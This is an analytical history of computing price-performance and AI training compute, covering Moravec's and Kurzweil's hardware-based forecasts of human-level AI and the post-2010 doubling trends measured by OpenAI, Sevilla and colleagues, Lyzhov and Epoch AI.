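The number of transistors on a chip is the measure closest to Moore's own, and it has doubled about every two years. Speed grew faster. According to Our World in Data, the capacity of computers doubled every 1.5 years between 1975 and 2009. Smaller transistors switch faster, so for a long time each new generation of chips ran at a higher rate as well as having more transistors. That rate rose from about 5 million cycles a second in 1981 to about 2 billion in 2000. It levelled off soon after, because faster chips produced more heat than engineers could remove at a reasonable cost. Since then,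 chips have become faster mainly by doing more operations at the same time.

Price-performance is the computing speed that a fixed sum of money buys. It can improve even when chips get no faster, for example when a factory makes the same chip more cheaply. In *The Progress of Computing* (2001), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that computer power grew by an average of 55% a year between 1940 and 2001, doubling every 19 months. He measured how well computers perform standard tasks for their cost, rather than counting components.

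This improvement was also uneven. Nordhaus found growth of less than 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s but around 80% a year after 1980, according to AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing*. The roboticist Hans Moravec saw a similar change in the data on 150 machines he collected in *Faster than exponential growth in computing power* (1998), where price-performance rose a thousandfold every 20 years before 1980 and every 10 years by the 1990s. The table converts these rates into doubling times and sets them beside the two halves of the training record.

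| Quantity | Earlier doubling time | Later doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Price-performance, Nordhaus | more than 31 months (1960s and 1970s) | 14 months (1980–2001) |
| Price-performance, Moravec | 24 months (1940–1980) | 12 months (1980–1997) |
| Training compute, Epoch AI's systems | about 5 years (1957–1986) | 15 months (1987–2009) |

Both hardware series and the training record show faster growth in the later decades. After the 1980s, training compute grew at nearly the same rate as price-performance. Before then it seems to have grown more slowly, although this estimate is very uncertain because it rests on few early systems.

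### Why training compute followed the hardware

If training compute grew at the same rate as price-performance, spending per run must have stayed roughly constant.

Training compute grew by a factor of 1.48 a year, while price-performance grew by a factor of 1.55 a year by Nordhaus's estimate. The ratio of the two is 0.95, so spending per run would have fallen by about 5% a year after inflation. Given the uncertainty in the doubling time, the change could be anything from a fall of 14% to a rise of 5%. Even a 5% annual rise would have multiplied spending by only about 20 over the 58 years, accounting for a little over four of the 41 doublings in training compute.

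MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* reaches a similar result from the cost of two computers. It estimates the cost, in today's money, of performing 10²⁶ FLOP on each, which it takes as the training compute of a present-day frontier model. Training would have cost about $9 billion trillion on ENIAC, a general-purpose electronic computer completed in 1946, and $12 billion on Titan, the fastest supercomputer of 2012.

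These two figures imply that the cost of a computation fell by a factor of about 750 billion in 66 years, halving every 20 months. (The post gives a factor of 719 trillion, apparently by mistake, since that is about a thousand times what its own cost figures imply.) MIT FutureTech estimates that training compute grew about 1.5-fold a year over the same period, or a doubling every 20 to 21 months. Better hardware can therefore account for nearly all of the increase.

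OpenAI suggests that training compute grew no faster because of limits on how much compute a single experiment could use and how much people were willing to spend on larger ones. A researcher with one computer could let it run for longer. Stretching a run from an hour to a month multiplies the compute by about 700, but after that hardly anyone wants to wait for the next doubling. Further growth required faster machines or more of them. Moravec claimed that AI programs were stuck for decades on computers of about 1 MIPS (a million instructions a second), so some researchers may not have had the faster machines.

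Few developers paid for many processors to train one AI system until the trend broke around 2010, after which the practice became common. Epoch AI's table includes two earlier exceptions, language models from June 2007 that used 400 and 1,500 processors. The larger one took about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train, roughly 18,000 times the trend value at that date. At one doubling every 21.3 months, a typical system would have needed another 25 years to reach that amount. Using 1,500 processors accounts for a factor of 1,500 in that lead, which leaves a factor of 12 from other sources.

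## 1976 to 2009: the dispute over whether AI lacked computing power

In the mid-1970s the standard computer for AI research was the PDP-10, which performed about a million instructions a second and cost about half a million dollars new. Hans Moravec, then at Stanford, was trying to make one steer a vehicle by television camera, but the computer needed several minutes to process each picture. He concluded that the PDP-10 was about a million times too slow to match a human brain, and that this was a major reason for AI's slow progress. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, disagreed.

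Moravec and Ray Kurzweil each repeatedly used hardware trends to predict when machines would reach human-level intelligence. These predictions depended on the assumption that computing power set the pace of AI. If the field mainly lacked ideas, hardware trends could not be used to predict the date.

### A shortfall of about a million

In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), Moravec arrived at the factor of a million in two ways, one of which was to compare the PDP-10 with human vision. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and the eye handles about ten images a second. Moravec assumed that the brain applies about a thousand simple operations, such as finding edges, to each image, because the visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of nerve cells that performs one such operation. That makes 10,000 operations a second, each on a million-point image. A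 carefully written program on the PDP-10 took 160 seconds to perform one operation, so the computer was 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec then divided this figure by ten, because a program does not need to apply every operation to every part of a picture.

Moravec also compared how fast brains and computers can change state, measured in bits (yes-or-no choices) per second. He assumed 40 billion neurons, each able to switch between firing and not firing a thousand times a second, for a total of 4 × 10¹³ bits per second. The PDP-10's rate was at most 10⁷. He called the ratio "about a million", though these figures give four million, a difference of only two doublings.

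The choice of what to compare matters much more. Moravec calculated that a processor's 100,000 switching devices could reach 10¹² bits a second if someone rewired them for each task, which would leave a gap of only a factor of 40. Sharing the machine with other users and programming it in a convenient language could cut one person's share to 10,000 bits a second. The gap would then be a factor of four billion, which is 27 doublings larger.

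### Why Moravec expected 1986 instead of 2016

A millionfold increase takes 20 doublings. If computing power doubled every two years from 1976, a computer as powerful as the brain would be available for the price of a PDP-10 in 2016. Moravec expected one to be available for a million dollars in about ten years.

Moravec expected a factor of a thousand in his millionfold increase to come from buying many small computers. He estimated that $1,000 would buy a machine somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10, so a million dollars would buy a thousand of them. He proposed connecting them through a network in which any processor could send messages to any other. The remaining factor of a thousand would come from falling prices. Electronics prices had fallen tenfold every five years, and Moravec expected them to fall a hundredfold over the next five years, as microprocessors found a mass market, and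 then tenfold again. The table shows how each assumption changes the date.

| Hardware | Growth in computing per dollar | Date |
|---|---|---|
| One computer at the PDP-10's price | Doubling every 24 months | 2016 |
| A thousand small computers | Doubling every 24 months | 1996 |
| A thousand small computers | Tenfold every 5 years | 1991 |
| A thousand small computers | 100-fold in 5 years, then tenfold in 5 | 1986 |

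The hardware arrived between the first date and the last. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, reports that Virginia Tech had connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10 trillion operations a second. At that price, half a million dollars bought about 8 × 10¹¹ operations a second, nearly a million times the PDP-10's speed. The gain took 28 years, or one doubling every 17 months. (This ignores inflation and treats all operations as equal.)

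Moravec's starting price also seems to have been far too low. In 1976 he priced a machine of almost 1 MIPS at $1,000, but by his later account 1 MIPS cost that much in 1990, after years of falling prices. A thousand small computers would therefore have given him a much smaller head start than he thought.

### McCarthy's reply

McCarthy disputed Moravec's conclusion in his notes, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He saw no guarantee that existing ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, which is a thousand times more than Moravec asked for and roughly what one H100 chip now provides. He also thought that the computers of 1976, if programmed well enough, could reach human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision. But he granted that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's millionfold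 increase.

McCarthy also pointed out that a slow computer can still finish a calculation. By Moravec's own figures, a PDP-10 would need 44 hours to apply all thousand operations to one picture. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, and a newer model would need only nine hours. If brute force could solve vision, he should have been able to demonstrate it on a single picture. McCarthy called Moravec's claim that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known "simply false".

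In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, a later version of his essay, Moravec (1978) explains that he often had to run his program on tens of images, which took hours, before he could judge a change to it. Many promising ideas would have made the program another 10 or 100 times slower, so each test would have taken days or weeks. At 44 hours an image, a test on thirty images would take almost two months.

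A slow computer therefore limits how many ideas a researcher can try, even if it could run the finished program. This is a good reply to McCarthy's challenge, because nobody had the finished program. But it doesn't show that more trials would have found one, and neither man had much evidence on that question.

### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec later added a historical argument in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He wrote that general computer power grew a hundred thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, doubling every 22 months, while the computers that ran AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS. As computers became cheaper, AI groups bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones and spread them over more researchers. The table combines the machines he lists with prices from *Power and Presence* (1998), a preview of a chapter from his book *Robot*.

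| Period | Typical computer for AI research | Price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | a few million dollars | a good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | up to $1 million | just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Late 1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | about 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

Moravec blamed tighter funding after the Vietnam War, as well as habit and a lingering belief that the early machines should have been powerful enough. In 1978 the largest scientific computers were already about 100 times as fast as a PDP-10 and cost about 20 times as much. At two years per doubling, a 100-fold increase in speed takes about 13 years.

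By 1990 computers were so cheap that researchers had little reason to buy cheaper ones, and further improvements went into speed. AI programs had about 30 MIPS available in 1994 and 500 in 1998. The caption to *AI's Sudden Boil*, a later version of Moravec's chart, gives 1,000 MIPS for 2000, or one doubling a year since 1990.

Over the same decade, programs became much better at reading text, recognising speech and driving. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec describes a vehicle that crossed the United States in 1995, steering itself more than 95% of the way. He took this as evidence for his view, but the vehicle's navigation ran on a 25-MIPS laptop. The largest computers of the 1970s were faster, but too big to fit in a car. Small, cheap computers and two decades of work on the programs made the experiment practical.

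Chess was the main exception to the stall. Computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines because a winning program was good advertising. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so Moravec rated Deep Blue at about 3 million MIPS for chess. Between 1956 and 1997 the number of move sequences chess machines could examine grew ten-million-fold, and their playing strength rose steadily from beginner to champion.

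### Hanson's objection

The journal that published Moravec's 1998 paper also published responses to it. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Hanson (1998) asked whose computer was supposed to determine how fast AI progressed. If it was the typical researcher's, the field could speed up by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. If it was the fastest one available to any AI researcher, Moravec should have given figures for the fastest machines instead of typical ones. Hanson recalled that some AI researchers had used Connection Machines, computers with thousands of small processors, before 1990.

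Moravec replied that AI had never had enough money for a real supercomputer. In 1992 he had tried half a dozen ways to run a robot program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors, but he never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, compared with 20 MIPS from his desktop workstation. Taking the computers from 99% of AI groups and giving them to the other 1% would have raised the computing power of each of those groups a hundredfold, which he thought was worth about seven years of progress. But he also thought the political damage would have cut funding by 90%.

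Hanson pointed out that even then each remaining researcher would have ten times as much computing as before, so by Moravec's logic the cut would still have sped up progress. Moravec answered with a small model. He assumed that a researcher and a 100-MIPS workstation each cost $100,000 a year, that human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, and that the cost of computing halves every year. The computing target is then 20 doublings away, so a thousand researchers with a workstation each would reach it in year 20. On the same total budget, 500 researchers with faster computers would reach it in year 19, while 125 researchers would reach it in year 17 and ten in year 14.

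Firing 99% of the field would therefore gain only six years. Moravec doubted that ten people could make enough attempts in that time, since he saw AI research as trial and error that depends partly on luck. Hanson replied that the model needed to include how many attempts AI would take and how that number depends on the number of researchers. He wrote that if adding people never made them less productive, the best plan would be to stop research, then hire millions on the day the hardware became cheap. The astronomers' rule for when to delay a large computation follows the same reasoning.

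Hanson also questioned the examples of chess, speech and handwriting. Many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they seemed limited by processor speed, and had worked instead on problems they thought depended on how much a program knew. Progress in the avoided fields could follow the hardware even if progress in the others did not. Moravec answered that most human thought is unconscious and needs both trillions of operations a second and a vast store of knowledge. He still considered computing power the main limit "under current circumstances", but agreed that other bottlenecks would appear if researchers suddenly had far more of it.

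In the same exchange, the computer scientist Włodzisław Duch argued that speed was necessary but that the right program structure was much harder to find for everyday thinking than for chess. Japan's Fifth Generation project of the 1980s had emphasised how fast its machines would reason, and little came of it. The difference Duch described limits what one can conclude from chess, where searching through possible moves makes unusually good use of extra speed.

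### How training compute grew on machines that got no faster

The 1952–2010 trend in training compute has no pause between 1960 and 1990. That seems to contradict Moravec's account, but MIPS measures speed, while training compute is a total. On the trend, training compute rose from about 7 × 10⁵ operations at the start of 1960 to 8 × 10¹⁰ at the start of 1990. If each instruction performs one operation, a 1-MIPS computer does the smaller amount in less than a second and the larger one in about 22 hours. (Arithmetic with decimals often took several instructions, so real runs would have been longer.)

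Longer runs alone could therefore have sustained the doublings for thirty years, but not for another thirty, because a run would have taken about 300 years by 2020.

Some researchers did run their programs for a long time. In 1996 the theorem-proving program EQP ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and found a proof that mathematicians had sought for sixty years. The run used about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ instructions, though EQP was searching for a proof, not training. In his reply to Hanson, Moravec mentioned running learning programs on a few dozen machines at a time, for weeks over the holidays. Thirty workstations like the one he had in 1992 would perform 7 × 10¹⁴ instructions in two weeks, several thousand times the trend value for 1992.

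Moravec was also describing different programs from those in the trend. He meant the typical AI program, and many of these followed rules written by people and involved no training. The trend is based on a small number of famous learning systems, whose developers may have had faster computers or more patience than their colleagues. Chess machines had the fastest hardware, but most learned little or nothing, so they hardly appear in the training record.

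Epoch AI's larger collection of early systems fits Moravec's account better than the single trend line does. Training compute in that collection also grew slowly at first and then rapidly. However, the change came a few years before 1990, the date Moravec gave for it, and the evidence for the slow period is limited.

### The dates Moravec and Kurzweil read off the curve

After 1976, Moravec revised his estimate of the brain's computing power, the price of a computer that could match it, and the date he expected such a computer. Kurzweil made similar forecasts, but he used a higher estimate of the brain's computing power and a growth rate that itself increased over time.

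| Forecast | Brain's speed (operations per second) | Computer | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976 | about 10¹² | $1 million | about 1986 |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | $10 million | before 2010 |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | $1,000 | 2030 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 | 2020s |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | supercomputer | 2010 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | $1,000 | about 2023 |

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec estimated that a computer needs a billion operations a second to detect edges and motion as well as the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He scaled this up by the number of neurons to get 10 trillion operations a second for the whole brain, which he equated in *The Universal Robot* (1991) to 10,000 of the leading supercomputers of the time. In 1998 he scaled up by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those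 in the retina. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so his new estimate was 100 trillion operations a second, or 100 million MIPS.

Moravec cited Deep Blue as support for this figure. The computer had about a thirtieth of that power and played about as well as Kasparov, and Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. He had no separate evidence for that fraction, so Deep Blue's performance is weak support. In the peer commentary, Anders Sandberg counted signals between groups of neurons and estimated 10¹⁶ operations a second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Reaching it would take six or seven more doublings.

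Moravec's dates allow for slower growth than he was reporting. A 500-MIPS computer of 1998 needed 17.6 doublings to reach 100 million MIPS. Doubling every year would get it there in 2015 or 2016, and doubling every 18 months would get it there in 2024. In *Rise of the Robots*, he likewise wrote that closing a millionfold gap would take 30 or 40 years "at the present pace", just after saying that computer power for a given price had doubled each year in the 1990s. Doubling every year would close that gap in 20 years. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* has nearly the same passage, but with "two or three decades".

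On a 2004 page, Moravec explained why his dates moved so far. In the mid-1970s he had imagined a project on the scale of the Apollo programme. By the end of the decade he hoped for an effort like that of the nuclear weapons laboratories, which might produce a sufficiently powerful supercomputer in about 20 years. By the mid-1980s even that seemed unlikely, so he asked when the hardware would be cheap enough without a special project. Between his 1976 and 1998 forecasts, his estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain rose a hundredfold, which added 6.6 doublings to the wait. The price he assumed for the computer fell from $1 million to $1,000, which added another ten. His dates therefore moved more because of what he thought people would pay than because of his estimate for the brain.

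Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶. He found that computing per dollar had doubled every three years early in the century and every year by its end, and fitted a curve in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially:

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

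By the formula, $1,000 buys 2.5 billion calculations a second in 2000 and reaches the brain's speed, 2 × 10¹⁶, in late 2023, though elsewhere in the essay Kurzweil gives "around 2020". The doubling time on his curve falls from 14 months in 2000 to 11 months in 2023. If it had stayed at its 2000 value, the brain's speed would cost $1,000 in about 2028, only four years later. The assumption that doubling speeds up matters much more for distant dates. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of ten billion brains in 2049, but at the 2000 doubling time that would happen in about 2068.

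Kurzweil's best-known date is 2045, for the "singularity", a profound and disruptive transformation of human capability. That date depends on even faster growth. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the argument from his 2005 book. In the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ calculations a second, and by the mid-2040s it would buy 10²⁶. That is 30 doublings in about 13 years, or one every five months. Each year's new computers would then have a billion times the power of all human brains today. AI Impacts objects that Kurzweil gives no clear reason for setting the threshold at a billion, when each year's new computers would already match all human brains in the early 2030s.

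### What arrived on schedule

In 1988, Moravec predicted that a supercomputer capable of 10 trillion operations a second would be available for $10 million before 2010. Virginia Tech had one by 2004, for about $6 million.

The evidence on the $1,000 forecasts is thinner. An unofficial transcript on Coconote, apparently of a recent talk by Kurzweil, gives the latest point on his chart as 65 billion calculations a second per dollar, or 6.5 × 10¹³ for $1,000. If that figure is right, hardware has reached Moravec's 1988 target of 10¹³ ahead of 2030 and is less than one doubling away from his 1998 target of 10¹⁴. Kurzweil's target of 2 × 10¹⁶ is about 300 times higher than the current figure. Reaching it would take another 14 years if AI chip performance per dollar keeps doubling every 20.9 months, as it has recently.

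Hardware reached Moravec's early targets, but human-level AI did not follow. The Virginia Tech machine had ten times the speed he had considered sufficient in 1976. Moravec noted that such supercomputers were not available for robotics, where his own company's vehicles still ran on about a billion operations a second, or "about the brainpower of a guppy". This lack of access explains why nobody had tried to run a human-level AI on one, but researchers might not have known what program to run even if they had access.

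His forecast for 2010 is a clearer test because it needed only cheap hardware. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec suggested that by then there might be human-sized robots, run by 5,000 MIPS computers, that owners could program for almost any simple chore. Such robots were still not common in 2010, even though computers of that speed were widespread. He does not expect human-level robots until 2040. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil has repeatedly predicted human-level AI for 2029.

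In 2001, Kurzweil called hardware "necessary but not sufficient". He expected the software to come from copying the design of the brain, helped by exponential progress in brain scanning. AI Impacts points out that he never compared the pace of that work with the pace of hardware progress, so he did not show that the software and hardware would be ready at the same time.

The forecasts also concern how fast a finished mind would run, and training one takes additional computing. Moravec expected manufacturers to train robot programs on supercomputers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the computer in each robot, then copy the trained programs into every machine. At two years per doubling, a thousandfold increase takes about 20 years, but a developer willing to spend a thousand times as much can have it immediately.

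## 2010 to 2019: training compute starts doubling within months

Around 2010, the doubling time of training compute fell from almost two years to about six months. Researchers started training on graphics chips, learned to spread one training run over many of them, and found companies willing to pay for it.

Histories of AI often date the change to September 2012, when AlexNet, a program from the University of Toronto, won the ImageNet image recognition competition. Its developers trained it on two graphics processing units (GPUs), chips designed for video games, which need the same simple calculation for a huge number of points at once. Training a neural network also requires many simple calculations at once.

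Sevilla and colleagues think 2010 fits the evidence better than 2012. Researchers had seen the value of GPUs for machine learning by 2005 and trained AlexNet's type of network on them by 2006. Networks about as deep as AlexNet existed by 2010, and speech-recognition researchers came to accept deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, between 2009 and early 2012. The choice of year hardly affects the growth rate. Across all the systems in the sample, training compute doubled every 5.6 months counting from 2010 and every 5.7 months counting from 2012. Training compute began to grow faster at the transition, without a sudden jump.

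### From two GPUs to eight hundred

*AI and Compute*, a May 2018 analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI, divides these years into periods by the hardware used for the largest results. Before 2012, few researchers used GPUs for machine learning. From 2012 to 2014, most results used one to eight GPUs, each with a peak speed of 1 to 2 trillion FLOP/s, because few groups had the infrastructure to train on more. From 2014 to 2016, the large results used 10 to 100 GPUs, each rated at 5 to 10 trillion FLOP/s.

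Training on several chips usually uses data parallelism, in which each chip processes a different share of the training examples and the system combines the results into one adjustment of the parameters. More chips therefore mean more examples per adjustment, but beyond some point the extra examples barely improve the adjustment. OpenAI attributes the limited value of larger runs before 2016 to these diminishing returns.

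Researchers then found several ways to use more chips. Some made training work with far more examples per adjustment to the network. Others chose methods that split into independent pieces. In architecture search, for example, a computer trains thousands of candidate networks to find a good design, and each candidate can run on its own chips. AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned the board game Go by playing against itself, and many such games can run at the same time. Specialised chips, such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), and faster connections between chips also helped.

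OpenAI's estimates for AlexNet and for Google's Neural Architecture Search of 2016 show how much each of the three factors in the table contributed to the increase in compute. OpenAI assumed that both runs achieved a third of the chips' peak speed, so these factors account for the entire increase.

| | AlexNet (2012) | Neural Architecture Search (2016) | Increase | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
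| Number of GPUs | 2 | 800 | 400-fold | 8.64 |
| Training time | 5.5 days | 28 days | 5.1-fold | 2.35 |
| Peak speed of each GPU | 1.58 trillion FLOP/s | 4.2 trillion FLOP/s | 2.7-fold | 1.41 |
| Training compute | 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 2.7 × 10²¹ FLOP | 5,400-fold | 12.40 |

Using more chips accounts for 70% of the doublings. Faster chips account for only 11%, or one doubling every three years, which is slower than Moore's law. This split is based on only two systems, but it agrees with OpenAI's conclusion that the growth came mainly from using more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them.

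The amount developers paid is uncertain. In 2018, OpenAI believed that the largest runs used hardware that cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy. Sevilla and colleagues cite outside estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, $12 million for AlphaStar (DeepMind's 2019 program for the video game StarCraft II), and $4.6 million for GPT-3. They treat all three as rough, and the AlphaGo Zero figure is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's. They suggest that media attention may have justified the cost of the two game programs, while GPT-3 could earn money as a product.

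### Two estimates of AlexNet's training compute

OpenAI used the two methods that Epoch AI still uses: counting operations and multiplying chip time by speed. Where possible, it applied both to the same system as a check. Its worked examples give amounts in PF, which here means 10¹⁵ operations. A petaflop/s-day is 86,400 PF, because a day has 86,400 seconds.

To count AlexNet's operations, OpenAI started from the 750 million multiply-and-add steps it takes to run one image through the network. Training takes the usual six operations per step. The developers used 1.2 million images and went through the whole set 90 times:

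1.2 million × 90 × 750 million × 6 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

OpenAI reports 470 PF, or 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, presumably because it rounded the inputs for publication.

The other method needs only the hardware and the training time. AlexNet's developers wrote that training took five to six days on two GTX 580 graphics cards. OpenAI took the middle of that range and assumed that the chips achieved 33% of their peak speed:

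2 × 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 5.5 days × 86,400 seconds × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

That is 500 PF, or 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, compared with 0.0054 from the count. The 6% difference equals about nine days of growth at the rate OpenAI found.

The two methods also agree fairly well for other systems. They give 7,300 and 8,100 PF for a 2014 translation model, and 26,000 and 21,000 PF for the speech recogniser Deep Speech 2. Even the largest gap among OpenAI's examples, 1.9 and 2.8 million PF for Neural Architecture Search, would shift a point on the trend by only about two months.

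### Eighteen doublings in five years

OpenAI applied these methods to 15 systems, chosen because they were well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and came with enough detail for an estimate. The best-fitting line had a doubling time of 3.43 months, according to AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), which preserves OpenAI's original wording. OpenAI first rounded this to 3.5 months and later to 3.4.

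Training compute rose more than 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, which came out almost exactly five years apart. That increase is 18.2 doublings, which take a little over five years at 3.4 months each and 36 years at two years each. OpenAI pointed out that doubling every 18 months would have produced only a 12-fold increase.

OpenAI expected the trend could continue for "several more years" and wrote that absolute limits were far away, since the world spent about $1 trillion a year on computing hardware. But by the waiting-time formula, going from $5 million of hardware to $1 trillion takes 17.6 doublings, or only five years at 3.4 months each. If chips' performance per dollar doubled every two years, spending would take nearly six years to reach $1 trillion, so the trend could not have lasted another decade.

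The trend also included only results that used a lot of compute. OpenAI listed several important results that needed little, including the original Transformer, which today's language models descend from. It used 0.089 petaflop/s-days. By OpenAI's figures, AlphaGo Zero used about 18,000 times as much a few months later.

### Why later studies found slower growth

Sevilla and colleagues studied about 100 systems from 2010 to early 2022, more than six times as many as OpenAI had. Across most of them, training compute doubled every 5.7 months, with a range of 4.3 to 9.0. From late 2015, starting with the first AlphaGo, a separate group of 16 systems from large companies used roughly 100 times as much compute as the rest. This group's training compute doubled more slowly, about every 10 months.

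The evidence that the large systems form a separate group is weak. Sevilla and colleagues picked them out by eye, then set a statistical threshold that selected them. They say they are not confident in the distinction and that about a dozen systems could reasonably go in either group. Two looser thresholds, which put more systems in the large group, lengthened its doubling time only slightly, from 10.3 months to 10.7 and 11.6.

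Alex Lyzhov argued in *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) that growth in training compute had almost stopped. The compute used in the largest training run less than doubled from 2018 to 2021, after doubling about ten times from 2015 to 2018. Lyzhov estimated that staying on OpenAI's trend would have required a run about 100 times as large as GPT-3, which would have cost $200 million to $1.5 billion. The 100-fold figure may be too low, because doubling every 3.4 months from AlphaGo Zero would have led to more than 2,000 times GPT-3's training compute by April 2021.

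OpenAI reported a doubling time of 3.4 months for training compute, Sevilla and colleagues reported 5.7 months, and Lyzhov reported more than two years. To find out why the estimates differed, Sevilla and colleagues split their data at December 2017, when OpenAI's sample ends.

| Systems | September 2012 to December 2017 | December 2017 to February 2022 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.7 months | 4.5 months | 5.7 months |
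| Without the large company models | 4.5 months | 4.2 months | 5.7 months |
| Large company models only (from September 2015) | 3.0 months | 8.7 months | 10.7 months |

Sevilla and colleagues used twice as many systems as OpenAI and got nearly the same result for the same period, so OpenAI had measured that period about right. They think OpenAI found faster growth because it mixed the two groups, starting with ordinary systems and ending with large company projects, which made its trend line too steep. Without the large models, growth was about as fast before the split as after it.

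The table shows faster growth in each half of the period than over the whole, which is possible because the lines fitted to the two halves do not meet. For all systems together, the earlier line ends at 10²¹ FLOP and the later one starts at 5 × 10¹⁹, twenty times lower, although training compute did not actually fall twentyfold in December 2017. Lines fitted to short periods depend heavily on the systems near their ends, so the figure for the whole period is more reliable.

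Epoch AI's current table supports the slower rate. With 428 systems since 2010, it gives yearly growth of 4.7-fold, or a doubling time of 5.4 months. (The headline above the table gives 4.4-fold, or 5.6 months.)

### How one system produced both the boom and the stall

The rise that OpenAI described ended with AlphaGo Zero, and the stall that Lyzhov described began with it. An unusually large system at the end of a period makes growth look faster, while one at the start makes it look slower.

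The estimate for AlphaGo Zero has also changed. OpenAI's 300,000-fold rise implies about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, but Epoch AI's current table lists 6.5 × 10²⁰, about 200 times less. Neither the notes to the table nor Epoch AI's *Changelog* explains the change. The new figure may leave out the compute used to simulate the games AlphaGo Zero learned from, which was most of its total. The next table shows the growth between AlexNet, AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3 under each estimate.

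| Interval | Length | Doubling time with AlphaGo Zero at 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP | Doubling time with AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero | 61 months | 3.3 months | 5.8 months |
| AlphaGo Zero to GPT-3 | 31 months | 28 months | 3.5 months |
| AlexNet to GPT-3 | 92 months | 4.8 months | 4.8 months |

The higher estimate of AlphaGo Zero's training compute implies that rapid growth was followed by a stall, while the lower one implies that growth sped up after 2017. The doubling time from AlexNet to GPT-3 is the same in both cases because it does not depend on AlphaGo Zero.

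Lyzhov was still right that the largest runs stopped growing for a while. In Epoch AI's current table, Google's translation system of September 2016 used 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. Almost three years later the record was only 8.7 × 10²¹, less than half a doubling higher. No system passed 10²² FLOP until September 2019, when NVIDIA published a group of language models. AlphaStar reached 1.1 × 10²³ the following month. In this data, the pause began earlier than Lyzhov thought and ended before he wrote about it.

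### The slowdown around 2018

In 2024, Epoch AI tested whether growth in frontier training compute had changed. It took models that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when they were released, and fitted several curves to them, including a simple exponential, one whose growth rate could change once, and one that could also jump in level at that point. It compared the curves using a score that favours a close fit and penalises complexity, then repeated the comparison on 1,000 random resamples of the data. The curve with one change in growth rate scored better than the simple exponential in every resample.

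Including AlphaGo Master and its successor, AlphaGo Zero, also lowers the estimated growth in frontier compute after the break from 4.2-fold a year (doubling every 5.8 months) to 3.3-fold (doubling every 7 months). Epoch AI preferred to leave them out because they are game-playing systems that spent most of their compute on simulated games. It later estimated that both systems used much less compute, which would reduce their influence on the trend.

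Frontier compute grew 6.9-fold a year between 2010 and June 2020, doubling every 4.3 months. The best-fitting date for the break in the growth rate is January 2018, but it could lie anywhere from October 2016 to August 2019. If the fitted curve is also allowed to jump at the break and the two AlphaGo systems are excluded, growth afterward is 4.8-fold a year, so the slowdown looks smaller. Epoch AI found no clear break in the wider set of notable models, whose compute grew 4.1-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024.

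Epoch AI's tentative explanation is a "compute overhang", meaning that experiments before 2018 were small compared with the hardware already available. Once developers saw that deep learning improved with scale, they could increase training compute quickly by using more of the existing chips. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, which take longer to build.

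AlexNet shows how large the unused capacity was. At the utilization OpenAI assumed, a thousand of the graphics cards it was trained on would have performed about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP in a month, nearly 3,000 times AlexNet's training compute. If computing power doubled every two years, an increase that large would take 23 years. The cards were on sale in 2012, but hardly anyone knew how to train one model on a thousand of them, and few would have paid to do it.

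Such a reserve can only be used up once, so if this explanation is right, growth should slow when experiments catch up with the hardware. Epoch AI's current table shows a pause at roughly the expected point, just below 10²² FLOP. But Epoch AI wrote that it did not have enough information to identify the cause and was not confident in this explanation.

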